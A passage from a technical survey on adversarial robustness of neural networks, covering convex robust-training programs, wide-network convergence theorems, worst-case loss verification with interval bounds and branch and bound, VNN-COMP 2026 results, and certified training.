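*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) cites a proof that, under mild conditions, sampling leaves the optimum unchanged. Yin and Lesage-Landry give a similar result that requires the sample to include the patterns of an optimal network. Nobody knows these in advance, and listing every pattern to be sure of including them is impractical.

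Pilanci and Ergen report that sampling often works better than gradient descent, while Yin and Lesage-Landry warn that it can do much worse. One remedy is to take the patterns from a network trained by gradient descent. But the usual program allows a positive and a negative neuron for each pattern, so its solution may have twice as many neurons as the original network. Yin and Lesage-Landry point out that any improvement may then come from the extra neurons and not from reaching a global optimum.

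A much lower training loss may not give a better classifier. Bai and colleagues used non-adversarial training to teach networks to tell 2s from 8s in MNIST, with squared loss and 24 sampled patterns. A general-purpose convex solver reached a training loss of 1.1 and a test accuracy of 71.0%, while gradient descent reached a loss of 422 and an accuracy of 98.9%. They attribute the solver's lower accuracy to overfitting. Their own faster solver, stopped after ten iterations at a loss of 223, also had a test accuracy of 98.9%.

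### Robust training on two datasets

Bai and colleagues tested the sampled robust program on two classification tasks. One used 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, reduced to 147 inputs each, with a budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. For this task they used 36 patterns, while the formula allows more than 10¹⁴⁰. The other used Mammographic Masses, a medical dataset with 581 training examples and five inputs, with a budget of 0.12 on standardised inputs and 120 patterns. The theorem on sampling covers neither experiment because it requires at least as many patterns as training examples.

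The next table gives average test accuracies, with and without a 40-step PGD attack, and the final training objectives. Ordinary and robust training have different objectives, so their values are comparable only within the same kind of training.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 subset | Ordinary, gradient descent | 79.6% | 45.6% | 0.315 |
| | Ordinary, convex | 81.0% | 0.4% | 0.007 |
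| | Robust, PGD | 76.6% | 62.4% | 0.822 |
| | Robust, convex | 78.4% | 66.8% | 0.651 |
| Mammographic Masses | Ordinary, gradient descent | 81.1% | 52.8% | 0.414 |
| | Ordinary, convex | 79.8% | 31.1% | 0.243 |
| | Robust, PGD | 81.4% | 74.0% | 0.696 |
| | Robust, convex | 80.0% | 75.7% | 0.966 |

On the images, the robust program did better than PGD training on all three measures. It also did better than two methods that train on verifier bounds, which reached 58.7% and 40.5% against PGD attacks. If both networks had the same width, the objectives are strong evidence that PGD training missed the best weights. The program's 0.651 is the exact objective of a real network. If the 0.822 for PGD training was measured with PGD attacks, the true value is at least that high.

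The order reversed on the medical data, where the program's objective was 0.966 and PGD training reached 0.696. Bai and colleagues expected this, because the program minimises an upper bound. Its objective was barely better than the hinge loss of 1 for a network that outputs 0 for every input. The perturbation sets may have left few places for a neuron to switch, as in the example with 32 points, and the small sample of patterns may also have contributed. The program's network was still slightly more accurate against PGD, and it trained in 38 seconds instead of 143. The robust objective on the training data was therefore a poor predictor of which network would be more robust on new data.

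Minimising the ordinary loss more thoroughly made robustness worse. Ordinary convex training had the lowest ordinary loss on both datasets and by far the worst accuracy under attack. On the image dataset, it nearly eliminated the training loss, but PGD fooled the resulting network on almost every test image.

### Penalties and retrained final layers

Larger datasets require further approximations. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024), another version of their paper on quadratic networks, replaces the constraints of the ReLU program with a penalty for violating them. This allows the use of Adam, a standard variant of stochastic gradient descent. The penalised problem is still convex, but its value may no longer be an upper bound, because a neuron that violates its constraint can switch on or off inside a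 perturbation set.

Kuelbs and colleagues start with all weights at zero, which meets every constraint, and report that violations remain negligible during training. However, their penalty applies to the sum of the constraints for vᵢ and wᵢ, so slack in one can offset a violation of the other, and a small penalty does not prove that either constraint holds.

They applied this method to CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. They replaced only the final layers of an already trained network with either a two-layer ReLU network, using 500 sampled patterns, or a quadratic network. For comparison, they trained a whole ResNet-18 with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The table shows test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on the images.

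| Network | Training data for the method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ReLU final layers | all | 92.0% | 81.3% | 67.6% | 52.2% | 40.1% |
| Robust ReLU final layers | 1% | 93.5% | 58.5% | 38.9% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| Robust quadratic final layers | 1% | 93.4% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 41.7% | 30.8% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | all | 92.8% | 73.2% | 52.0% | 27.6% | 16.9% |
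| Ordinary training | all | 94.0% | 58.8% | 38.6% | 24.6% | 17.0% |

With the full dataset, the ReLU layers more than doubled the accuracy at 8/255. With 1% of the data, they gave no clear benefit, while the quadratic layers still helped considerably. Kuelbs and colleagues explain that a quadratic network is less flexible and so overfits less when data are scarce.

None of these accuracies comes with a global optimality guarantee for the whole network. The earlier layers stay as ordinary training left them. The ReLU program protects against changes to the features those layers compute, within an ℓ1 budget of 40, but the attacker changes pixels. No theorem in the paper relates pixel changes to feature changes, and a small change to an image could move its features by more than 40.

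The baseline is also weak, because sharpness-aware minimisation does not train on adversarial examples. A network trained with PGD would have been a more informative comparison. Kuelbs and colleagues report the attack sizes for CIFAR-10 but not the method. They used FGSM on their smaller datasets. If they also used it on CIFAR-10, the true robust accuracy could be far lower, because FGSM can miss errors that PGD finds.

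## Convergence proofs for very wide networks

Another group of theorems covers adversarial training with its usual gradient steps, which convex reformulations replace with a different procedure. Most of them require the network to be extremely wide and its weights to stay close to their random starting values. The network is then almost a linear function of its weights, so the robust loss is almost convex.

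### Why a wide network is nearly linear

Consider a network with m hidden neurons:

f_θ(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, uⱼ·x)

Each aⱼ stays at +1 or −1, each uⱼ starts as a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and the input x has length 1. Suppose training moves every uⱼ by at most R/√m. Each neuron can then change the output by at most R/m. About half of the neurons are on at x, so together they can change it by about R/2, however wide the network is.

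The output is linear in the weights uⱼ except where a neuron switches on or off. A neuron can switch only if uⱼ·x started within R/√m of zero, which happens with probability about 0.8R/√m. Each of the m neurons that switches adds an error of at most R/m to the linear approximation, so the total error is at most about 0.8R²/√m. With R = 10, training can change the output by about 5, while the error is at most about 0.8 with 10,000 neurons and 0.08 with a million.

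The linear approximation is

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇_θ f_θ₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights. It is linear in the weights but not in the input, so the boundary between classes can still be curved. Fitting this model amounts to fitting a kernel machine in which the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. As the width grows, this similarity approaches a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For the network above, the NTK of x and x′ is x·x′ times the probability that a random neuron is on at both inputs.

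Near the starting weights, the argument showing that robust training is convex for linear classifiers therefore also applies, up to the approximation error. But the approximation has to hold at every input the adversary can reach, whereas proofs for ordinary training require it only at the n training points.

### Convergence against the training attack

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved a theorem of this kind for deep ReLU networks and an arbitrary attack A. Let L_A(θ) be the average training loss when A chooses the perturbations, and let φ(θ) be the robust loss, as before. The network has H trained layers of m neurons each, between a first and a last layer that keep their random weights. The ball B(R) contains all weights for which each trained layer is within a distance R/√m of its starting value. If a gradient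 step takes the weights out of the ball, the method moves them back to its nearest point. With high probability over the random start, some step t then satisfies

L_A(θₜ) ≤ min over θ in B(R) of φ(θ) + τ

where τ is the tolerance. The theorem assumes that all inputs have length 1, before and after perturbation, and that the loss is convex and smooth in the network's output, with a bounded slope. Cross-entropy qualifies. The width m must be at least a constant times R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and at least a constant times d².

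The proof tracks the distance from the current weights to θ\*, the best weights in the ball. Each gradient step treats the perturbed examples as fixed, and on fixed examples the loss is almost convex, so the step brings the weights closer to θ\* whenever their loss on those examples exceeds that of θ\* by more than a small amount. The loss of θ\* on those examples is at most φ(θ\*), its loss under the worst allowed perturbation. The distance therefore shrinks as long as L_A(θₜ) exceeds φ(θ\*) by more than τ. It can't keep shrinking this way indefinitely, so at some step L_A(θₜ) is at most φ(θ\*) + τ. The argument doesn't require the robust loss to fall at every step, so it doesn't rely on the false corollary of Danskin's theorem.

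The left side of the inequality uses the attack from training, while the right side uses the worst perturbations. If the attack always finds the worst perturbation, L_A equals φ, and the optimality gap within the ball is at most τ. If the attack is weak, the theorem does not bound the robust loss. Even an attack that leaves every input unchanged meets the assumptions. The theorem then guarantees only a low loss on clean examples, which a network in this regime can achieve while still having poor robustness. Less extreme attacks have the same problem. In the earlier two-neuron example, the worst hinge loss was twice the loss that FGSM found.

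Gao and colleagues note that a stronger training attack gives a stronger guarantee, and they leave attacks other than the one used in training to future work. Their abstract nevertheless concludes that "adversarial training finds a robust classifier", which holds only if the training attack is close to exact.

The required width is far beyond that of any network in use. With R = 1, τ = 0.1, five trained layers and a constant of 1, the first condition gives 5¹⁶ × 10⁷, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ neurons per layer. Each weight matrix would have about 2 × 10³⁶ entries. The widest layers of ResNet-18 have 512 channels. The theorem's constant is unspecified, but it would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to reduce the width to that level. Raising R to 10 would multiply the width by a billion, and doubling the number of layers would multiply it by 65,536. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that extra depth can only make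 their bound worse.

Robust training needs some extra capacity. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC-dimension of a class of classifiers, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. To robustly fit every labelling of n well-separated points in d dimensions, a class needs a VC-dimension of at least order nd, whereas order n log n is enough for ordinary fitting. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million, which a network with tens of millions of weights could plausibly reach. Meeting this condition may not be sufficient, but it is so much weaker than the width condition that the enormous widths probably come from the method of proof and not from the problem.

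### Showing that the ball contains a good network

The best network in the ball may still be poor. To compare the trained network with all networks, we need to know that the ball contains weights with a robust loss near zero. The loss cannot be negative, so no network could do much better than those weights.

Gao and colleagues show this for two-layer networks with smooth activations, assuming that some function in the class generated by the NTK fits every perturbed training point. For the squared ReLU, they instead assume that the perturbation sets of examples with different labels do not overlap, even after flipping the sign of every coordinate in either set. Some step of adversarial training then has L_A(θₜ) ≤ τ, but the width must grow as τ^(−(d+1)) log(1/τ). For MNIST, with d = 784 and τ = 0.1, the width is more than 10⁷⁸⁵ if the constant is 1.

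Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on d. They study two-layer networks with ordinary ReLUs and do not need to move the weights back into a ball. Inputs have length 1, the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of ε, and any two training points are at least s apart, with s > 2ε. Let γ = s(s − 2ε). For a convex loss with bounded slope that is zero when the output equals the label, they prove that L_A(θₜ) ≤ τ at some step t. The width is polynomial in d and (n/τ)^(1/γ), and the number of steps is polynomial in (n/τ)^(1/γ). The bound is again on the loss against the training attack.

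One part of the proof extends the linear approximation to all inputs. The approximation must hold at every point of a fine grid of inputs, and the number of points is exponential in d. Earlier proofs bounded the chance of failure at a single input so loosely that covering the grid would have needed a width exponential in d. Zhang and colleagues show that this chance is exponentially small in m^(1/3), so a width polynomial in d is enough.

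The other part constructs a good network near the start. It begins with the function

f\*(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ q(xᵢ·x)

where q is a polynomial chosen so that q(xᵢ·x) is close to 1 when x is within ε of xᵢ and close to 0 when x is at least s − ε away. A perturbed training point is close to its original and far from all the others, so f\* gives it nearly the right label. A sufficiently wide network can approximate f\* without moving far from its starting weights. However, f\* is essentially a lookup table of the training set, with an output near zero at any input far from all the training points. The theorem therefore explains how adversarial training can fit its training data, but does not show that the result will work on new inputs.

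Zhang and colleagues describe the width as polynomial, but this holds only if γ stays constant as the problem grows, because the width is exponential in 1/γ, as they acknowledge. The next table uses n = 50,000, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05.

| Smallest distance s | γ | (n/τ)^(1/γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.5 × 10⁴ |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | about 10²⁸⁵ |

Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that s would be about 1.22 for random points, that budgets in practice are usually at most 0.05, and that few CIFAR-10 images are very close to another. But s is the smallest distance between any two training points, even if they have the same label, so one pair of near-duplicates can make the bound useless. They suggest leaving such images out and counting them as errors.

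Even the first row greatly underestimates the width, which may be a high power of the last column. The proof bounds the degree of q by D = (24/γ) ln(48n/τ) and its coefficients by a constant times 2^(6D)/γ. In the first row, D is about 300 and 2^(6D) is about 10⁵³⁹. The width in the proof grows as a power of the coefficient bound.

### Optimal error on new data

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, bound the robust loss on the whole population instead of the training sample. They study two-layer ReLU networks with logistic loss and assume an ideal adversary, which finds an exact worst perturbation at every training step. They do not require separability, so labels may be noisy and the perturbation sets of different classes may overlap. With a wide enough network, enough training examples and early stopping, the robust loss comes arbitrarily close to the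 lowest value achievable over all measurable functions, a much larger class than the networks of one architecture.

When classes overlap, the lowest possible robust loss may be well above zero, so zero training loss is no longer the right target. Li and Telgarsky instead compare the trained network with a reference network whose weights are near the starting weights. They show that the trained network is not much worse than the reference on the training data, extend the comparison to the population, and then choose a reference whose robust loss is close to the lowest possible.

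Early stopping keeps the weights near their initial values, which limits how far the training loss and the population loss can differ. Li and Telgarsky cite experiments in which longer adversarial training lowered robust error on the training data but quickly raised it on test data. The guarantee therefore applies to weights that may be far from minimising the robust training loss. Reaching a global optimum on the sample can require a different amount of training from reaching one on the population.

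A low robust loss also does not guarantee a low robust error, as the earlier example with three data points showed. Li and Telgarsky prove that this can be fixed by choosing a threshold t and predicting +1 only when the output is at least t, instead of at least 0. In that example, a threshold just above the near-optimal function's largest output makes it predict −1 everywhere, which lowers its robust error from 1 to the optimal 1/2. In general, with the best threshold,

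excess robust error ≤ 1.22 √(excess robust loss)

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value, and the logistic loss uses natural logarithms. The square root makes this expensive. To guarantee an excess error of one percentage point, the excess loss must be below 0.00007.

### An analysis that includes the attack

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), prove that the attack works instead of assuming it. Their proof has no width condition and allows the weights to start anywhere within a bounded region. Their networks have one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a slope α between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. The proof relies on a strong assumption about the data, that some linear classifier separates the classes with a margin ρ larger than the ℓ2 budget ε.

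Mianjy and Arora's attack is PGD with a modified loss. If z is the margin, the usual logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), and the "reflected" loss is −log(1 + e^z). Both rise as the margin falls, so the same perturbation maximizes both. But the reflected loss is steepest where the network is confidently right, which is where the usual loss is almost flat, so the attack has a useful gradient before it gets close to an error. They prove that if some allowed perturbation causes a sufficiently confident error, this attack finds one that is nearly as damaging. In their experiments, the change of loss made no significant difference to test performance.

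For the whole training procedure, they bound the β-robust error. This is the share of new inputs that some allowed perturbation causes the network to misclassify by a margin of more than β, once the hidden weights are rescaled to a total length of 1. This error is at most 2τ after on the order of 1/((ρ − ε)²α²τ²) training steps, each on a new example. With inputs of length at most 1, ρ = 0.2, ε = 0.1, α = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the full formula gives about 310 million steps for a β-robust error of at most 10%. Unlike the widths above, this number of steps is feasible on a computer.

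The allowance β must be at least 2ε(1 − α)κ√m, where κ is the size of each output weight and m is the width. In the same example, this minimum is about 16% of the network's largest possible output, and errors with a smaller margin do not count. Mianjy and Arora note that starting with a smaller κ makes β as small as desired. But this shrinks all the outputs in the same proportion, so for the same hidden weights, the same errors still do not count. The allowance can be zero only when α = 1, which makes the network linear.

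Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that such data also don't require a nonlinear network, since a linear classifier already achieves zero robust error. Their theorem shows that adversarial training with a real attack can succeed on a non-convex problem, though the result is no more robust than a linear classifier. The earlier theorems of Gao and Zhang and their colleagues allow any attack and bound the loss only against that attack, contrary to Mianjy and Arora's statement that earlier work assumed access to optimal attacks.

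### Games between two networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove convergence to a saddle point when both players are two-layer networks. The loss is convex in one network's outputs and concave in the other's, although it is not convex-concave in the weights. This property is called hidden convexity.

Hidden convexity alone does not stop gradient descent from getting stuck. The loss (F − 1)² is convex in the output F, but if F = θ² for a weight θ, the gradient with respect to θ is zero at θ = 0, where the loss is 1, even though θ = 1 gives a loss of 0. The gradient is zero there because small changes in θ have no first-order effect on F. For a network with many outputs, the corresponding test uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If its smallest singular value is zero, there is some direction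 in which small weight changes cannot move the outputs to first order.

If the smallest singular value of each network's Jacobian stays safely above zero and the hidden convexity is strong, the loss satisfies the two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. A player whose gradient is near zero is then close to its best reply. Under this condition, saddle points, global minimax points and stationary points are the same, so a gradient method solves the game if it finds a stationary point. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that random starting weights in a wide network give a suitable Jacobian with high probability, and that when the players take gradient steps in turn, their weights don't move far enough for the Jacobian to degenerate.

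Their theorem covers losses that consist of a strongly convex function of F, minus a strongly convex function of G, plus a coupling term that is linear in each of F and G when the other is fixed. It assumes that a saddle point exists, that both networks take their inputs from fixed datasets of n examples, and that their activations are smooth, which excludes ReLUs. The width of each network must be at least of order μ²n³/d, where d is the input dimension and μ measures the strength of the convexity. For CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000, d = 3,072) with μ = 1, this is about 4 × 10¹⁰ neurons, before constants and logarithmic factors.

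A second theorem covers games in which the weights are random and fixed, and each player chooses an input to its own network. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis tested this on rock-paper-scissors, with each player controlling five numbers that its network turned into a strategy. Both players converged to choosing each move a third of the time. This setting is relevant to attacks on fixed networks, but it doesn't involve training weights.

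The abstract names adversarial training as an application, but the theorem on training weights does not cover robust training as defined here. In robust training, the adversary changes the network's input, so the loss depends on f_θ(x + δ), which does not couple f_θ and δ in the form the theorem requires. For a network with a hidden layer, the loss is also generally not concave in δ, and the adversary has a hard budget instead of a strongly convex penalty. In one example, the paper replaces δ with the output of a second network and suggests that hidden convexity appears "under appropriate conditions", but the generated input still passes through the classifier, so the same difficulty remains. In their review of earlier work, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis separate adversarial training from games because its target is a minimiser, not a saddle point. Extending their theorem to robust training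 would therefore also require handling problems that have no saddle point.

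## Checking the worst-case loss of a trained network

Confirming that a training method has returned the best possible weights requires knowing their robust loss. For fixed weights, computing this loss means finding the worst perturbation of every training example, which is a global maximisation problem. A formula solves it for linear classifiers, and the S-procedure solves it for quadratic networks when perturbations are bounded in ℓ2 norm. For most other networks, researchers have to compute upper and lower bounds on the loss instead.

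An attack such as PGD returns one perturbation, and the loss at that perturbation is a lower bound on the worst-case loss because another perturbation may cause a higher loss. A verifier proves an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set. We know the worst-case loss exactly only when the two bounds are equal. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes adversarial training as using the lower bound in place of the worst-case loss, and certified training as using the upper bound.

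### Bounding a two-neuron network

The earlier network f(x) = max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x) − 1 shows how far apart the bounds can be. The input is again x = 0.1 with label −1, but the budget is now 0.4, so the adversary can choose any input from −0.3 to 0.5. FGSM moves right to 0.5, where the output is −0.5 and the hinge loss is 0.5, so the worst loss is at least 0.5.

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the cheapest verifier, gives an upper bound. It passes a range of values through the network instead of a single input:

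1. The input lies between −0.3 and 0.5.
2. The first neuron, max(0, x), therefore lies between 0 and 0.5, and the second, max(0, −x), lies between 0 and 0.3.
3. The output is at most 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.4.

An output of 0.4 would be an error with a hinge loss of 1.4. But no allowed input produces that output, because the first neuron reaches 0.5 only at x = 0.5 and the second reaches 0.3 only at x = −0.3. IBP computes its bound as if both neurons could reach their highest values at the same input.

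Branch and bound closes the gap between the computed bound and the true worst-case loss. The verifier picks an unstable neuron, one that may be on for some allowed inputs and off for others, and bounds the output separately for each state.

| Case | Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Highest output | Highest hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
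| First neuron on | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| First neuron off | −0.3 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The two cases cover every allowed input, so the worst loss is at most 0.9 and the adversary cannot cause an error. If PGD starts left of zero, it reaches x = −0.3, where the loss is 0.9. This matches the upper bound, so the worst loss is exactly 0.9.

A linear relaxation can tighten the bound without splitting by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Between −0.3 and 0.5, the first neuron is at most 0.625x + 0.1875 and the second is at most 0.1875 − 0.375x. The output is therefore at most −0.25 − 0.5x, which is highest at x = −0.3, where it equals −0.1. This bound is tighter than IBP's because x stays in the formula until the last step. It is exact here because the network has only one input and both output weights are positive. In larger networks,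 linear relaxations usually leave a gap, and verifiers split neurons to close it.

One split is rarely enough for a large network, so the verifier keeps splitting each case it cannot yet prove. If it fixes the state of every neuron, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer. Branch and bound is therefore complete, unlike IBP or linear relaxations alone. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, but most proofs need far fewer. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, list search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases for five networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The choice of which neuron to split also matters. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate splits two levels deep before choosing one, and solve up to 57% more problems than with existing rules.

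### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Deciding whether any allowed perturbation makes a ReLU network err is NP-complete. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) credits this result to Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Sälzer and Lange (2021). An error is easy to confirm by running the network, but finding one is hard because a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle.

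The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning true. The neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if a and b are false and c is true, which is the only choice that violates this clause, and 0 for every other choice. Two more neurons per variable give max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The network adds all these terms, so its output can reach zero exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output reaches zero would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which would prove P = NP.

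The result concerns the hardest networks, and many others are manageable. The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, included 100 random puzzles encoded as networks in much this way, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that four of the thirteen tools solved all of them.

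### When attacks missed the errors

Verifiers could not handle most networks of practical size, so researchers usually measured robustness with attacks. Several defences looked strong only because the attacks were weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors. Better attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences without this flaw.

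For example, a gradient-based search can miss damaging perturbations when a classifier rounds its inputs. The classifier's output stays constant until an input crosses a rounding threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search does not move. A search that does not depend on this gradient can still find the perturbations.

This is a serious problem for optimality claims because a training method that minimises the loss found by a weak attack can lower that loss either by making the network more robust or by making the attack stop working. In an extreme case, the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did well against FGSM but failed completely against PGD.

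Researchers responded by standardising the attacks. AutoAttack is a fixed collection of them, some using gradients and others using only the network's outputs. *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to more than 120 models, cites a large study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all of the original evaluations. Someone could design a defence that defeats those particular attacks, so the leaderboard also accepts results from attacks tailored to one defence.

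Measured accuracy has risen considerably under this stricter testing. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 45.8% in 2017, against a weaker attack. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page lists three later RobustBench entries for the same budget, with accuracies of 66.1% (Gowal and colleagues, 2021), 70.7% (Wang and colleagues, 2023) and 71.1% (Peng and colleagues, 2023). The full leaderboard may contain higher figures.

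These figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. According to its website, RobustBench focuses mostly on measured robustness and refers readers elsewhere for proofs. For networks trained with PGD, the true values are probably not far below the measured ones, since stronger attacks found few extra errors in the CIFAR-10 network of Liu and colleagues. But stronger attacks found many more errors in the MNIST networks, so a small gap on one dataset does not guarantee a small gap on another.

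### What verifiers can settle in 2026

VNN-COMP is the best guide to what complete verification can do. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. In each, a tool had to either prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems (1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations) and left about 6% undecided. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108.

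The next table gives the winner's results on five sets of problems. The time limit for VGG-16 is an average.

| Network | Weights | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
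| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its problems let the adversary change only one pixel. The transformers are tiny by comparison, but their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the winner left 77 cases undecided even with a budget of 1/255. These shares also don't apply to ordinary test images, because both residual-network benchmarks exclude images that a simple linear relaxation could already verify.

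Other perturbation sets need different ways of splitting the problem. If an adversary can change any five pixels of a 28 × 28 image, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He et al., 2026) splits on groups of pixels instead of neurons. It verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, while the best earlier method verified 42.5% and 61.4%.

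Software errors can also undermine a proof. At VNN-COMP, eight of the thirteen tools gave incorrect results or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool did so 94 times, and even the winner did so once, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden violations. A false proof is detected only if another tool finds a violation. One lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but ACT had incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks. If any were false, the other tools would have struggled to expose them, because the transformer benchmark leaves out images on which a long PGD attack succeeds. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will eventually require proofs that other programs can check.

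Rounding also complicates the check, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network runs in finite precision. If the worst margin is very close to zero, the network can classify the same input correctly on one machine and incorrectly on another.

The exact robust error also doesn't determine the robust loss. With two classes and one output, the lowest margin determines the highest loss. With more classes, a verifier usually finds the lowest margin against each wrong class separately, and different perturbations may produce those margins. Suppose the adversary can choose between two perturbations, one that reduces the correct class's margin to 0 over the second class and 4 over the third, and another that does the reverse. Each gives a cross-entropy of about 1.01. Combining the two lowest margins, both zero, gives log₂ 3, about 1.58, which neither perturbation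 can achieve. So even a complete verifier, used in this way, may give only an upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy.

### Training on a verifier's bound

Certified training is designed to produce networks that are easy to verify. For each example, it computes a verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the average of these bounds. This average is a surrogate objective that is never below the robust loss, so a low value guarantees a low robust loss on the training data.

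Most of the bounds come from convex relaxations, which replace the possible values of each neuron with a larger convex set. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that using these relaxations does not necessarily make the training loss convex in the weights. The one-neuron example that showed ordinary training to be non-convex also shows this for IBP. With ε = 0.25, IBP gives a hinge loss of 1 at both of the weight settings compared there, but 2.25 halfway between them. Certified training is therefore not guaranteed in general to find the global optimum of even its own surrogate loss.

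Training on IBP bounds alone produces networks that are easy to verify but less accurate on unaltered inputs. Newer methods mix the verifier's bound with the loss that an attack finds. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

α · (verifier's bound) + (1 − α) · (attack's loss)

for a fixed α between 0 and 1. This mixture is no longer a bound in either direction. In the two-neuron example, FGSM gives 0.5, IBP gives 1.4 and the true worst loss is 0.9. The mixture is 0.725 with α = 0.25 and 0.95 with α = 0.5. Minimising it does not guarantee a low robust loss, so researchers run a complete verifier on the network after training.

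Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP for VNN-COMP 2026 and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on each, using 10,000 test images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose prediction the verifier proved correct under every allowed perturbation. The last column adds the undecided images to this share, which gives an upper bound on the robust accuracy.

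| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
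| | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

There are enough undecided cases to affect comparisons. At a budget of 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one could still be more robust. Resolving this would take a lot of computing, since the wide network's 1,433 undecided images alone took 16.6 days if the verifier ran them one at a time. A claim about the training optimum would require checking the robust error on all 50,000 training images, which could take about five times as long.

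At a budget of 8/255, we know the standard network's robust accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points, but that accuracy is about half of the 71.1% that Peng and colleagues' network achieved against AutoAttack. Nobody has a comparably tight lower bound on the robust accuracy of networks like theirs because, as De Palma notes, verifiers cannot certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time.

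### Tighter bounds, worse networks

IBP often gives better results than much tighter relaxations, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true robust loss and minimising it should give a more robust network. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations and a budget of 0.3. They scored each relaxation's tightness by how much it could certify on an ordinary network over a range of budgets, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

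| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
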